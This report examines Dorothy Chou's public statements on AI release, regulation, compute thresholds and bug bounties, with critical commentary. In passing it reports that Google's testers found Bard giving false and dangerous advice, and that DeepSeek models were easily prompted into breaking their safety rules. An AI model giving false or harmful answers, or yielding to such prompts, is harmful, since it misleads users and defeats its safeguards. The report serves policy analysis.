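# Dorothy Chou's conference talks and interviews on AI governance since 2020

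## Dorothy Chou's roles and the record of public appearances since 2020

Dorothy Chou is a technology policy and communications specialist who spent about nine years at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, and became an adviser to it in 2026. For much of that time she ran public affairs, which covers work with governments, regulators and public debate. Since 2023 she has spoken on podcasts and at conferences and written in the press about how companies should release AI systems, how governments should regulate them and who should fund the science that uses them.

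Chou, who is not a technical researcher, has a degree in international politics from Georgetown University in Washington, and her published biographies list jobs in policy, communications and public engagement. Her statements matter mainly because Google DeepMind builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world and she, as its head of public affairs, argues its case to lawmakers. In Tech'ed Up's *AI Deep Dive • Dorothy Chou (Google DeepMind)*, a podcast interview from early 2023, Chou described the work on a good day as "translating the public interest to the company" while helping policymakers and the public get what they want from the technology. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, responded more harshly to an article she wrote later that year. Its reply, *Now gosh, yes, this does surprise, doesn't it?*, cast her as the voice of an incumbent afraid of new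 rivals. Either description could fit her job. Chou tends to say "we" when giving an opinion, so her own views are often hard to separate from her employer's.

### DeepMind, ChatGPT and AlphaFold

DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In early 2023 Chou said it had about 1,500 staff in the UK, France, Canada and the United States, and described its mission as solving intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity. That April Google merged the company with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. The short name, DeepMind, is still common, including in Chou's own biographies.

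The merger came five months after OpenAI, a San Francisco rival backed by Microsoft, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which learns patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to produce new text. Researchers had worked with such models for years, but now anyone with a web browser could try one. AI policy, until then a specialist subject, became front-page news within weeks, and most of what Chou has said in public about releasing and regulating AI dates from after that point. Google DeepMind released its own answer to ChatGPT, a family of models called Gemini, in December 2023.

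AlphaFold, a different kind of system, is the example Chou cites most often when asked what AI is good for. A protein is a long chain of smaller molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape determines what the protein does in the body. On Tech'ed Up, Chou gave the example of the Covid virus's spike protein, which vaccine designers had to target. She also pointed to Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, which researchers link to misfolded proteins. Biologists traditionally worked out each shape by experiment, which Chou said took a doctoral student four to five years and a lot of expensive machinery. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's sequence. It learned to do so from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists began contributing structures to in 1971.

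DeepMind has released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known, and AlphaFold's lead developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Chou's comparison with the doctoral student is rough because some structures took much less time and the quality of the predictions varies. A predicted structure is also far from being a medicine. Chou's favourite application is work with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a nonprofit that develops treatments for illnesses with little commercial market, such as Chagas disease and leishmaniasis.

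### Google, Dropbox and Uber

Chou spent seven years at Google in communications and public policy. Her best-known work there is the Transparency Report, which Google began publishing in 2010. It discloses, by country, how many requests governments have made for user data and for the removal of content, and how often Google complied. People may never learn that the police have requested their account details, but the published totals let outsiders see how often each government makes such requests. The totals cannot show whether any particular request was justified.

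Other companies took up the practice. *Dorothy Chou*, the speaker page for EQUALL 2023, a London Business School conference, counts more than 70 technology companies using such reports, and *Dorothy Chou*, a 2026 UCLPartners staff page, counts nearly 90. Both credit Chou with creating the first one, but this is somewhat uncertain because her many online biographies repeat one another almost word for word and probably go back to a text that she supplied. The episode is still useful background to her views on AI, because one company's disclosure practice became an industry norm and Chou later looked for norms of that kind in AI.

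After Google, she led corporate communications at Dropbox and then worked at Uber on policy for consumer protection, safety and self-driving cars. The EQUALL page also describes a campaign she started at Uber with civil rights activists to help people with low-level misdemeanours on their records find work. Uber took on roughly 7,000 drivers as a result. On Tech'ed Up, she cited Uber as a warning and wondered whether it could have worked more closely with the transport sector when it disrupted the taxi trade.

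### Job titles at DeepMind

Chou's title changed several times. At the start of 2023 she was head of public affairs at DeepMind. Common Magic's *Dorothy Chou*, a list of coaches for a weekend event in about April 2023, gives her the same title. Her Guardian byline that August and *Fireside Chat*, Outset Capital and Generally Intelligent's invitation to an event in San Francisco that December, both use it too.

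By April 2024 the wording had changed to "leads Policy & Public Engagement", which appears in both AI Summit London's *Dorothy Chou* and Slush's *Dorothy Chou*, from a start-up conference in Helsinki. The latter puts the phrase under the headline "Head of Policy at DeepMind". By the autumn of 2024 she was leading the company's Public Engagement Lab, a team that tries to imagine what futures with AI could look like, according to Designing with AI's *Dorothy Chou*, the notes to a podcast. In 2025 her title was director of public engagement, and she still held it on 11 February 2026, when UCLPartners (2026) announced her appointment as its chair. UCLPartners now lists her as a strategic adviser to Google DeepMind and a former director. These dates come from listings and announcements, so she may have changed jobs some months earlier.

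Chou's move from public affairs to public engagement changed her work as well as her title. Public engagement means involving people outside a company in discussions of what it builds. UCLPartners describes her work as director in terms of partnerships with health, science and public institutions, and does not mention lawmakers. She helped lead the AI for Science Fund, a Google programme that pays for research using AI, and advised senior colleagues on research ethics. The subjects she discussed in public also shifted, from regulation in 2023 and early 2024 towards public trust and science funding.

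Chou very probably spent nine years at Google DeepMind in total, and the evidence for her leading the Public Engagement Lab covers less than two of them. Existential Hope states that she ran the lab for all nine years in *How tech can earn public trust*, its notes to a podcast from mid-2026. The Foresight Institute, the nonprofit that produces the podcast, repeats this in *Dorothy Chou On How tech can earn public trust*. Nine years would take the lab back to 2017, but Chou was introducing herself as head of public affairs in 2023, and the lab does not appear in her biographies before late 2024. Existential Hope titled the podcast's opening chapter "Why Dorothy Chou is leaving Google DeepMind after nine years". On a panel in Stockholm in mid-2024, Chou said she had been at the company for seven years, which also gives a start in about 2017.

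Chou's main new role, from the end of February 2026, is chair of UCLPartners, which works with the National Health Service, universities and companies to bring new treatments and technology into care. She leads on strategy and partnerships across healthcare, life sciences and health technology, while the chief executive, Chris Laing, runs the organisation day to day. On her appointment, she spoke of the need to rethink how innovation reaches frontline staff.

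Chou has also been an angel investor with Atomico, a large European venture capital firm, since at least 2023. By late 2024 she was a venture partner at Ada Ventures, where she looks for founders whom other investors overlook. She therefore has experience in venture capital herself when she later argues that it cannot pay for early scientific research on its own.

### Appearances, 2020 to 2026

A search found no dated talks or interviews from 2020 to 2022, but one short text may come from those years. In *20/30 Visions*, published by the investment firm Bridges Fund Management, Chou (2024) expected AI's capabilities to take "huge leaps forward" within five years. She wanted developers to stop optimising the technology for people who had always been privileged, and thought this might require changes to markets, policy and social norms that no single institution could bring about. The file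 went online in July 2024, but the biography beside it lists her as leading public affairs, a title that no longer appeared in her other listings by then. Bridges was founded in 2002, so *20/30 Visions* may be a twentieth-anniversary collection looking ahead to 2030. That would date the piece to 2022, though this is a guess.

The Tech'ed Up interview has no date either, but its contents suggest that it was recorded between February and April 2023. Chou recommended Ted Chiang's essay on ChatGPT, which The New Yorker published that February, and she described DeepMind without mentioning the April merger. The host, Niki Christoff, was a friend who had worked with Chou at both Google and Uber and had known her for about 16 years.

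Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that sets up philanthropic funds for research, published two written pieces on science funding that feature Chou. In *Funding the Future of Science*, she answers questions from Tom Kalil, who heads the organisation. She wrote the other, *Rethinking AI for Science Funding*, with Zoë Brammer, a colleague at Google DeepMind. Kalil's questions are well informed, but he was not an outsider, because Renaissance Philanthropy was at the time a partner in a $30 million Google.org funding challenge that Chou was promoting.

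The table sets out the appearances in rough order of date.

| Date | Event or outlet | Format | Title at the time | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online July 2024, probably older | *20/30 Visions*, Bridges Fund Management | Short written piece | Leads public affairs | Text |
| February to April 2023 | Tech'ed Up | Podcast | Head of public affairs | Recording and transcript |
| About April 2023 | Common Magic | Coach at a weekend event | Head of public affairs | Listing only |
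| 2023 | EQUALL, London Business School | Conference | Head of public affairs | Listing only |
| August 2023 | The Guardian | Newspaper article | Head of public affairs | Text |
| December 2023 | Outset Capital and Generally Intelligent, San Francisco | Fireside chat | Head of public affairs | Listing only |
| Probably June 2024 | AI Summit London | Conference | Leads policy and public engagement | Listing only |
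| 2023 or 2024 | Slush, Helsinki | Conference | Head of policy | Listing only |
| Mid-2024 | Stockholm | Panel | Not established | Transcript |
| Autumn 2024 | Designing with AI | Podcast | Leads Public Engagement Lab | Recording and show notes |
| 2025 | SXSW London | Conference, venture capital track | Director of public engagement | Listing only |
| About 2026 | Renaissance Philanthropy, with Tom Kalil | Written interview | Not given | Text |
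| About 2026 | Renaissance Philanthropy, with Zoë Brammer | Article | Director of public engagement | Text |
| 2026 | SXSW London | Venture juror | Director of public engagement | Listing only |
| Mid-2026 | Existential Hope | Podcast | Adviser | Recording, transcript and show notes |

Two of the years are uncertain. The AI Summit London listing has no year, but an archived copy dates from April 2024. The summit takes place each June, and a conference website in April normally shows the speakers for the coming edition. Chou was also still using the older title in December 2023, so 2024 is the better guess. The archived copy of the Slush page is from September 2024. Because the conference meets in late autumn, the page could be left over from 2023 or could be an early announcement for 2024, and Chou's title does not show which.

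The San Francisco chat is easier to date, because the hosts wrote that Google had announced Gemini "earlier this week", and the announcement came on 6 December 2023. Outset Capital invests in AI start-ups and Generally Intelligent was an AI research company, so Chou's audience would have included people building the technology. The hosts planned to ask about the state of AI policy, the world before and after ChatGPT, the consequences of the merger with Google Brain, and how founders could make themselves heard by policymakers. No recording or transcript has turned up, so it is not known what Chou said.

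The SXSW London entries have less to do with AI governance than her job title might suggest. SXSW London's *Dorothy Chou* (2025) lists her on the venture capital track, and *Dorothy Chou* (2026) lists her as a member of the venture jury. Both times, she was there at least partly as an investor.

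## Early 2023: cautious release, public participation and gaps in data

Chou and Niki Christoff probably recorded their Tech'ed Up conversation in late February or March 2023, while Chou was in Washington to talk to policymakers about AI. Christoff complained about headlines on people goading a chatbot into acting like a toxic romantic partner, apparently referring to the New York Times column of 16 February about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They talked about ChatGPT throughout but never mentioned Bard, the chatbot that Google opened to the public on 21 March, which is weak evidence that they spoke before the launch.

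Chou set out a principle for releasing AI systems, and Bard was an early test of it. She also argued that the public should have more say over AI and that the data behind it leaves out too many people.

### Testing before release

Chou argued that a technology able to transform society deserves exceptional care. She said DeepMind had therefore decided that companies should not beta test on the public. In a beta test, people outside the development team try an unfinished product and report problems. She acknowledged that developers cannot find out whether a system works, or improve it, unless people use it. But she said a company has many options between keeping a system closed and giving everyone an early version. It can test with a wide range of people, make sure the system works for them, and only then open it to all. She added that a company that expects to disrupt an industry should also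 talk to that industry.

This is an argument for staged release, in which a company opens a system to growing groups of testers before releasing it to the general public. Chou liked OpenArt, a start-up whose software generates new designs from a fashion designer's earlier work. She also thought that ChatGPT could make a big difference to children with dyslexia, though she did not discuss how a delay would affect them. But when she asked herself whether everyone should have access to ChatGPT right away, she answered "Maybe not".

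She also did not say how good a system must be before a company releases it. Later in the interview she listed qualities that she wanted from generative AI and said companies should consider when releasing it. She wanted it to be grounded, which roughly means that its answers rest on real sources, as well as accurate, fair and, if possible, harmless. No chatbot of 2023 reliably met that description, so a strict reading would have kept all of them off the market. A looser reading would have allowed any of them after some testing, which even ChatGPT had undergone. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that the company had run a beta test before the release.

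### Google's launch of Bard

Google opened Bard in the United States and Britain first. The company's announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), called it "an early experiment" and promised more countries over time. Members of the public had to join a waitlist, according to *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot* (Liedtke, 2023), which described the product as Google's attempt to counter Microsoft's early lead. As described, the rollout was close to what Chou recommended, since Google's staff had tried the chatbot first and the public gained access gradually.

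The staff tests went badly, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in April and reprinted by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). It draws on 18 current and former workers and on screenshots of internal discussions. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another asked how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would lead to a crash, and a third got scuba-diving advice likely to cause serious injury or death. Digital Trends' summary of the investigation adds that a worker had pleaded in February for Google not to launch Bard, and that scores of colleagues agreed. In March, by this account, the company's AI governance lead overruled a risk evaluation that had found the chatbot unready.

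These complaints expose a gap in Chou's principle, because she did not say what kind of test result should halt a release. Google's testers found dangerous errors in Bard, but the company was free to launch it anyway. Staged release protects the public only if a bad result can stop the next stage. The complaints do not show how often Bard failed or whether it was worse than ChatGPT.

In fairness to Chou, she was describing DeepMind's policy, and DeepMind was still separate from the Google teams that built Bard. The April merger ended that separation, and by December Bard was running on a Gemini model.

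### OpenAI's case for wide use

Sandro Gianella, who led OpenAI's policy work in Europe and the Middle East, argued the opposing case on the Stockholm panel in mid-2024. The audience came from family offices, which manage rich families' wealth. The transcript comes from the moderator's podcast, Billion Dollar Moves. Chou and Gianella had known each other for about 20 years and often agreed, though the moderator seemed to want more disagreement.

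Gianella said that OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a research preview. Developers could already build products on GPT-3.5, the model behind it, and OpenAI wondered why so few did. It added a simple chat window to help people understand what the technology could do. The day before the launch, a colleague wrote in an internal message that nobody expected a fuss.

Gianella thought the fuss was useful. When more people use a system, they learn what it does well and where it fails, and they tell the company about biases and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Regulators can then discuss rules for something they have seen at work. The drawback, he admitted, was that many people now took a single chatbot to be the whole purpose of the technology.

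OpenAI did not follow this reasoning with every product. It had demonstrated its video generator, Sora, to the public but had delayed its release while consulting filmmakers and other artists about how to introduce it. Chou had recommended much the same approach in 2023. The two companies' representatives therefore agreed that the release of some systems should be delayed, but disagreed about which ones.

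The moderator, Sarah Chen-Spellings, reminded Chou of a "recent interview" in which Chou had reportedly said that OpenAI released its technology too soon and without guardrails. A search did not find that interview. The Tech'ed Up conversation loosely fits the description, but it was more than a year old by then, and Chou mostly implied her criticism of OpenAI in it.

Chou neither repeated nor withdrew the criticism. She said that OpenAI could take risks that a company owned by Google could not, "for all kinds of reasons", and attributed this to the different stages that organisations go through. This is a weaker position than the one she took in 2023, when she said that transformative technology deserves care, a principle that should apply to anyone who builds it. In Stockholm she made caution sound partly like a result of being owned by a large company with more to lose.

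She did not list Google's reasons, but Mustafa Suleyman has named some of them. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, later worked on LaMDA, Google's chatbot before Bard, and was running Microsoft's AI business when he gave his account. Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI CEO says Google nearly launched "ChatGPT" before OpenAI* reports his view that safety concerns, internal sceptics and fear of disrupting Google's search business held back the launch. ITPro quotes him as saying, "We were desperate to try and ship it." As a competitor, he had an interest in making Google look slow. Google employees gave a more flattering explanation in The Star's *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (2023), another reprint of the Bloomberg report. They attributed the early caution to the technology's power and the ethical questions it raised. Both accounts are probably partly true, and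 if so, Google's caution before ChatGPT is poor evidence of how it would behave once a rival had moved first.

As her own example of restraint, Chou said that DeepMind had held back its first language-model paper until it could publish it with its taxonomy of the harms that such models might cause. She was probably referring to the paper on Gopher, a model that DeepMind announced in December 2021 alongside a study of such harms. DeepMind did delay the paper for the sake of safety, but a paper is much easier to delay than a product that competitors already offer.

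A story Chou told Christoff about her mother supports both sides. Her mother, a scientist, had tried ChatGPT the night before and noticed that it gave no citations and answered differently in Chinese. This is the sort of learning Gianella had in mind. But Chou's mother knew what to look for, and she worried that other people were taking the answers as fact. Wide use uncovers faults quickly, but some users will be harmed by faults they don't notice. Gianella's point about regulators is stronger, because ChatGPT made AI a front-page political subject within weeks, which years of published research, including DeepMind's taxonomy of harms, had not done.

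### A public mandate

In addition to testing, Chou wanted people to have a say in how AI systems enter their lives. She said that companies should seek a "public mandate" for technology rather than impose it on society. She began with government, which the technology industry has historically treated as unimportant. She told Christoff that this was a mistake because voters elect officials, which makes government "literally your biggest user signal". A user signal is information about what customers want, which companies usually get from clicks and sales. Elections also include people who never use a product but have to live with its effects. However, they are a very imprecise signal, since few voters choose candidates for their views on AI.

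Christoff objected that the public trusts neither government nor big technology companies. Chou did not dispute this, and argued that society needs new institutions because the old ones have weakened. She said that people used to work out what a new technology would mean for them through unions, especially in Europe, and that the American media had also changed a great deal. She asked where the public spaces for such conversations were now, and conceded that the technology industry had not worked out how to take public input well.

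DeepMind itself held a series of round tables, asking different industries how they would incorporate the technology. Chou named no participants and reported no conclusions, so the interview does not show what DeepMind learned or whether it changed anything. Asking industries how they would use AI also presupposes that they would use it. An industry that wanted to keep AI out of part of its work would have to challenge that premise, and its employees and customers might not be present. Meetings like these can improve a product, but it is harder to see them as a source of a public mandate, since a mandate means little if the public cannot refuse it.

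Gianella had a similar idea of a "social license" for AI companies to keep advancing. He thought it would depend largely on whether they could show, within about three years, that AI was solving real problems. In his view, companies would release the technology first and earn acceptance through results. Chou wanted the conversation to come earlier, which is more respectful of the public but more difficult, because people have to judge something they have not yet used. She did not say who would grant the mandate, how anyone would measure it, or what a company should do if it did not get one.

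### The Obsidian Collection and contrasting data sets

Chou's third argument was about the people whom AI systems serve badly. DeepMind aims to build artificial general intelligence, usually understood as a system that can match people across the full range of mental tasks. Chou asked whether a system should be called "general" if it does not serve people at the margins. Companies often release a product that works for the majority and treat it as good enough for everyone else. She objected that the same people get the "good enough" version every time, rather than different groups sharing the burden, so the failures add up to an injustice.

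A company that stages a release but picks its early testers from its own social circle will miss these failures, however long it tests. Chou called for more diverse decision-makers partly to address this problem.

She traced some of AI's biggest problems to gaps in data, and her example was the Obsidian Collection, a Chicago organisation that digitises the archives of Black newspapers. Chou said its founder, whom she did not name, asked her son to look up an incident from her childhood on Google, and he found nothing. The founder, Angela Ford, is quoted telling much the same story in Illinois Wesleyan University's *Free Digital Archive of Black Newspapers Goes Live*. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Archives of Historic Black Newspapers Are Going Digital* adds that Ford had gone to the Chicago Defender's archive for clippings about her grandmother, a businesswoman in the 1950s, and found the archive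 in bad condition. The collection went online in 2018, and by February 2021 it had made more than 250,000 images, articles and other items public, according to Talks at Google (2021).

Ford found that some events were missing from the internet, while others appeared only in accounts by people from outside her community. Scanning more pages helps with the missing events but less with the outsiders' accounts, which is why Chou liked the idea of Black communities labelling their own data. Chicago magazine reported that Ford was excited about giving Google more accurate metadata (the descriptions attached to each picture) for images of African Americans. Chou did not mention that Google's arts and culture project was already a partner in the work. She asked who gets paid for it but did not answer, and the partnership makes that partly a question for her employer's parent company.

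Community archives take years to build and will always be tiny beside the rest of the internet. Chou thought this was less of an obstacle than it seems, because developers do not need a perfect data set. They can start with a reference set and then expose the system to contrasting ones. She compared this to growing up, saying that she and Christoff had each started with the "data set" of a particular childhood and changed as they came across others. She also said that a perfect set is impossible because moral standards shift within 10 or 20 years, so developers should keep retraining their systems and filling the gaps.

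Some of this matches how developers work. After a language model's initial training, they fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of carefully chosen text. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but it is better at changing how a model responds than at teaching it many new facts, and much of what Ford's son could not find was factual. Chou did not explain how developers should choose the contrasting material or how much they would need, and she gave no example of a system that had improved this way. Her comparison with childhood also has limits, because a person who meets two conflicting accounts can find out which is right, while ordinary training mainly pushes a model towards whatever text its developers supply.

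More data cannot solve every problem of this kind. In Stockholm, Chou mentioned DeepMind's research on fairness for unobservable characteristics, such as sexuality. If a data set does not record who is gay, developers have no simple way to check whether their system treats gay people worse, but collecting that information could put some of them in danger.

### Scientists, governments and Rawls

Near the end of the interview, Chou explained why she was asking the builders of AI to do much more than obey the law. She described a traditional arrangement in which scientists innovate, companies support them, and government regulates. She believed moral responsibility could no longer be split this way, because the scientists who build an advanced system are the main people who understand or can forecast its effects. Governments that wait for those effects to appear will act late, and she feared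 their laws would by then be out of date. She wanted a "real renegotiation" of everyone's role, including that of investors and company boards, and much more dialogue between scientists and policymakers.

The launch of ChatGPT supports Chou's round tables more than it supports her faith in scientists' foresight. According to Gianella, researchers had seen the advance in capabilities coming, yet OpenAI did not expect the public to take much notice of the product. Scientists can tell a government what a system can do, but predicting its effect on schools or law firms also requires people who know those institutions. Those who build AI systems also have a financial interest in their forecasts, so governments need some expertise of their own to check them.

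Chou attributed the traditional split to the philosopher John Rawls and described his *A Theory of Justice* as the basis of most American systems. Both claims are wrong. The book came out in 1971, nearly two centuries after the US Constitution. In it, Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society's main institutions if they did not know their own place in that society. His answer was equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, with economic inequalities allowed only where they benefit the worst off. He did not argue that scientists should innovate and leave the consequences to government.

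Chou may have been thinking of a division of labour that Rawls set out more fully in later work, in which public institutions keep the background conditions fair and individuals and associations are free to pursue their own aims within the rules. Her version replaces individuals and associations with scientists and companies. But Rawls also held that everyone has a duty to support just institutions and help bring them about, so on his view a scientist could not leave justice entirely to the state. His concern for the worst off would have better supported Chou's argument about people at the margins.

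## August 2023 to mid-2024: how AI should be regulated

In August 2023 Chou wrote in the Guardian that AI companies were not afraid of regulation and wanted it to be international and inclusive. She argued that AI could do a great deal of good, citing AlphaFold, but that careless development could do serious harm, citing misinformation and biased algorithms in criminal sentencing. She said developers' own principles would not be enough to prevent these harms, so society also needed new institutions with the expertise and authority to oversee the technology.

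Chou wanted AI laboratories to set up internal checks, investors to attach conditions to their money, and the industry to adopt practices from cybersecurity. She did not propose a single regulator, but she wanted governments to coordinate because AI's benefits and risks cross borders. She thought AI had more varied uses than nuclear power, so its institutions would need a wider mix of skills, including knowledge of how technology affects society. She used "inclusive" to mean that historically excluded communities should take part. She welcomed the Atlantic Declaration, a June 2023 agreement between Britain and the United States that covered AI, as a promising start.

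Chou wanted institutions with authority, but she did not say in the article whether they could stop a company from releasing a system. Her earlier advice on testing had the same gap.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics had been suspicious of AI companies' calls for regulation for months. They feared regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that government intervention was critical to managing the risks of large language models. The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) covered his testimony that month.

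Commentators disagreed about what regulatory capture would look like. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, told The Verge that regulation "invariably favours incumbents". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, worried that the rules would be too weak. She expected a licensing system to become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let companies carry on as before without real liability. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, welcomed Britain and America's promise to cooperate on AI safety but warned that rules written by big technology companies alone would probably be the wrong ones.

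The argument intensified in the autumn. Slashdot's *Big Tech Wants AI Regulation. The Rest of Silicon Valley is Skeptical* carries a Washington Post report on investors, software executives and open-source developers who saw Google's and OpenAI's support for regulation as "a cynical ploy". Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, warned in Stars and Stripes (2023) that lobbying could lead to rules that disadvantage smaller companies. Altman replied that he wanted regulation for established companies with powerful models, and that governments should avoid damaging competition.

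The Adam Smith Institute made the same accusation against Chou directly. It argued that politics tends to produce too much regulation because existing companies can lobby and future ones cannot. This is a reasonable general point, but the passage it quoted from Chou was about how venture capitalists invest, not about law. She had asked them to stop "bankrolling companies that prioritise novelty over safety and ethics", and praised Atomico for putting social and environmental conditions in its term sheets, the documents that outline an investment. A founder who dislikes such conditions can look for another investor.

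Chou did not answer the charge of capture in the article. Her demand for inclusion comes closest to a reply, since companies would find it harder to dominate an institution that gave other groups real power. However, taking part in discussions gives a group much less power than a vote does, and large companies can afford to send staff to every meeting. On Tech'ed Up a few months earlier, she had said that more competition in AI "can only be a good thing".

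The American state laws that followed fit West's fear better than Mostaque's. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it largely spares start-ups. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that these companies must publish and follow a safety framework but can choose the standards in it. A California Assembly committee analysis lists concessions to the bill's opponents, including raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and removing independent audits. These sources do not show what Chou or Google asked for.

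### Markets, norms and laws

Chou took her general view of regulation from Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar. On Tech'ed Up she said the three main ways to change behaviour were markets, norms among companies, and laws that spread the behaviour a society wants. Investors could demand that start-ups build accurate and fair systems. Conferences could set requirements for the papers they accept, and researchers could retire data sets known to be badly biased. She thought investors, executives and boards had a much faster effect than governments on how AI entered society.

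She still wanted legislation. The United States had regulated the internet sector by sector rather than through one general law. Chou thought sector rules remained necessary but that AI also needed broader guardrails, because it can spread without new physical infrastructure and could entrench or disrupt existing power. In Stockholm she gave music as an example of creative policy. Napster and Kazaa had let people swap songs without permission, and she credited new rights and licensing arrangements with moving listeners first to iTunes and later to Spotify.

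Lessig's scheme has a fourth part, architecture, the way a system's design makes some actions easy and others impossible. Chou left it out, although it matters a great deal for AI. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and withdraw it. But once a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy it, and governments cannot recall the copies by passing a law later. The music example depends on architecture too, since iTunes sold songs with software locks on copying.

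### The 10^26 threshold

In Stockholm, Chou applied her earlier fear of outdated laws to a reporting rule in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Companies had to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. Chou thought the rule was tied too closely to current technology and called the number "not really meaningful when everything is becoming more efficient", according to the Billion Dollar Moves transcript.

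Suppose that a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train, and that better methods halve that number every eight months. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated roughly that pace for language models. After eight months, a developer could train an equally capable and dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 operations and would not have to report it. After two years, training it would take 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the reporting threshold.

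The leading companies, however, keep building larger models. If one of them also quadrupled its computing every year, its largest model after two years would use about 2.6 × 10^27 operations, far above the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore keep identifying the companies at the frontier while missing versions of their earlier models that need less computing. Chou's objection is strong if a government wants to catch every model above a certain level of danger, but much weaker if it wants to decide which developers to watch most closely.

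Computing power is also a more practical measure, because a company can estimate it before training starts but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Chou asked for standards that would "stand the test of time" but suggested no other measure. A rule based on abilities would track danger better, but small developers might then have to pay for tests to prove that they were exempt. That would give critics who warned of regulatory capture a stronger argument than they had against the computing threshold.

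### What happened to the thresholds

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, before it could become obsolete. The order had also been more flexible than Chou suggested. It set a lower limit of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences and let the commerce secretary revise the figures.

Lawmakers elsewhere kept the basic idea.

| Rule | Training threshold | What else decides coverage | Position |
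|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 operations | Lower limit for biological data | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | European Commission can also designate models below the limit | Duties began August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Most duties require revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Heaviest duties require revenue above $500 million | Takes effect January 2027 |

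The EU's version of the limit best addresses Chou's point. A model above the limit is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its developer can argue otherwise. The Commission can also change the limit, or designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

California's law, SB 53, is more rigid. An earlier draft let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The final law instead requires a state department to report each year from 2027 on whether the definitions need changing, and leaves any change to the legislature. Singer and Phillips-Robins, both at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, raised almost the same objection as Chou, that more efficient training could put riskier models below the threshold. In late 2025 the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, already fell below it, though US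 government tests had found them far easier to hijack, or to prompt into breaking their safety rules, than similar American models. Brookings notes a further criticism, that thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", with very different duties for companies just above and just below them.

New York moved further from Chou's position. Its original law also covered models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is one of the main ways to get similar abilities with less computing. The legislature dropped that provision and a test based on training costs, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Hochul signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Another law firm, Davis Polk,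 points out that New York and California both count later fine-tuning towards a model's total computing. This closes one loophole but doesn't cover new models that need little computing to train from the start.

Chou was right about the weakness of a fixed number, but lawmakers still found it useful. They may have valued a clear, shared definition more than a precise one. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that an Illinois law will start in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three states' emphasis on transparency with an argument close to Chou's, that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

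It is still undecided which companies AI regulation should cover. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report that Ziosi wrote with Singer as lead writer, treats this choice as one of the main decisions in implementing SB 53. In November 2026 California published recommendations for baseline standards that every AI company would have to meet, which would make the threshold for coverage less important. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that could instead limit the computing that companies use.

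There is less sign of the international regulation that Chou wanted. The European limit is a tenth of the American states' limit. Within the United States, a federal order directed agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

### Bug bounties and responsible disclosure

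Chou's most concrete proposal came from software security. Many companies pay bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find flaws in their products. Under a related norm, responsible disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it, often 90 days, before publishing. On Tech'ed Up, Chou said she wanted the same for AI, starting with bias, so that people would try to break a system while working with its developer to improve it. She repeated the idea in the Guardian and in Stockholm, where she stressed that the security industry had developed this norm before any regulator required it.

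Twitter had already set a small precedent in 2021, when it offered prizes for finding bias in the software that cropped users' pictures. The winning entry showed that the software favoured slim, young and light-skinned faces. Bias suits a bounty in one way, because outsiders may notice failures that a company's staff miss. But while a security researcher can usually demonstrate that a flaw lets an intruder in, people can disagree about whether a model's answer is unfair, and a single bad answer proves little about how the model treats a group.

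In Stockholm, Chou said that some AI problems "might require three more years of research to solve", so a 90-day deadline is hard to apply to them. Engineers can often trace an ordinary bug to particular lines of code and replace them, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. A change that stops one bad answer may leave the cause in place or break something else. If the finder publishes after 90 days, attackers may learn about a weakness that nobody can repair, but three years of silence would leave users trusting a faulty system.

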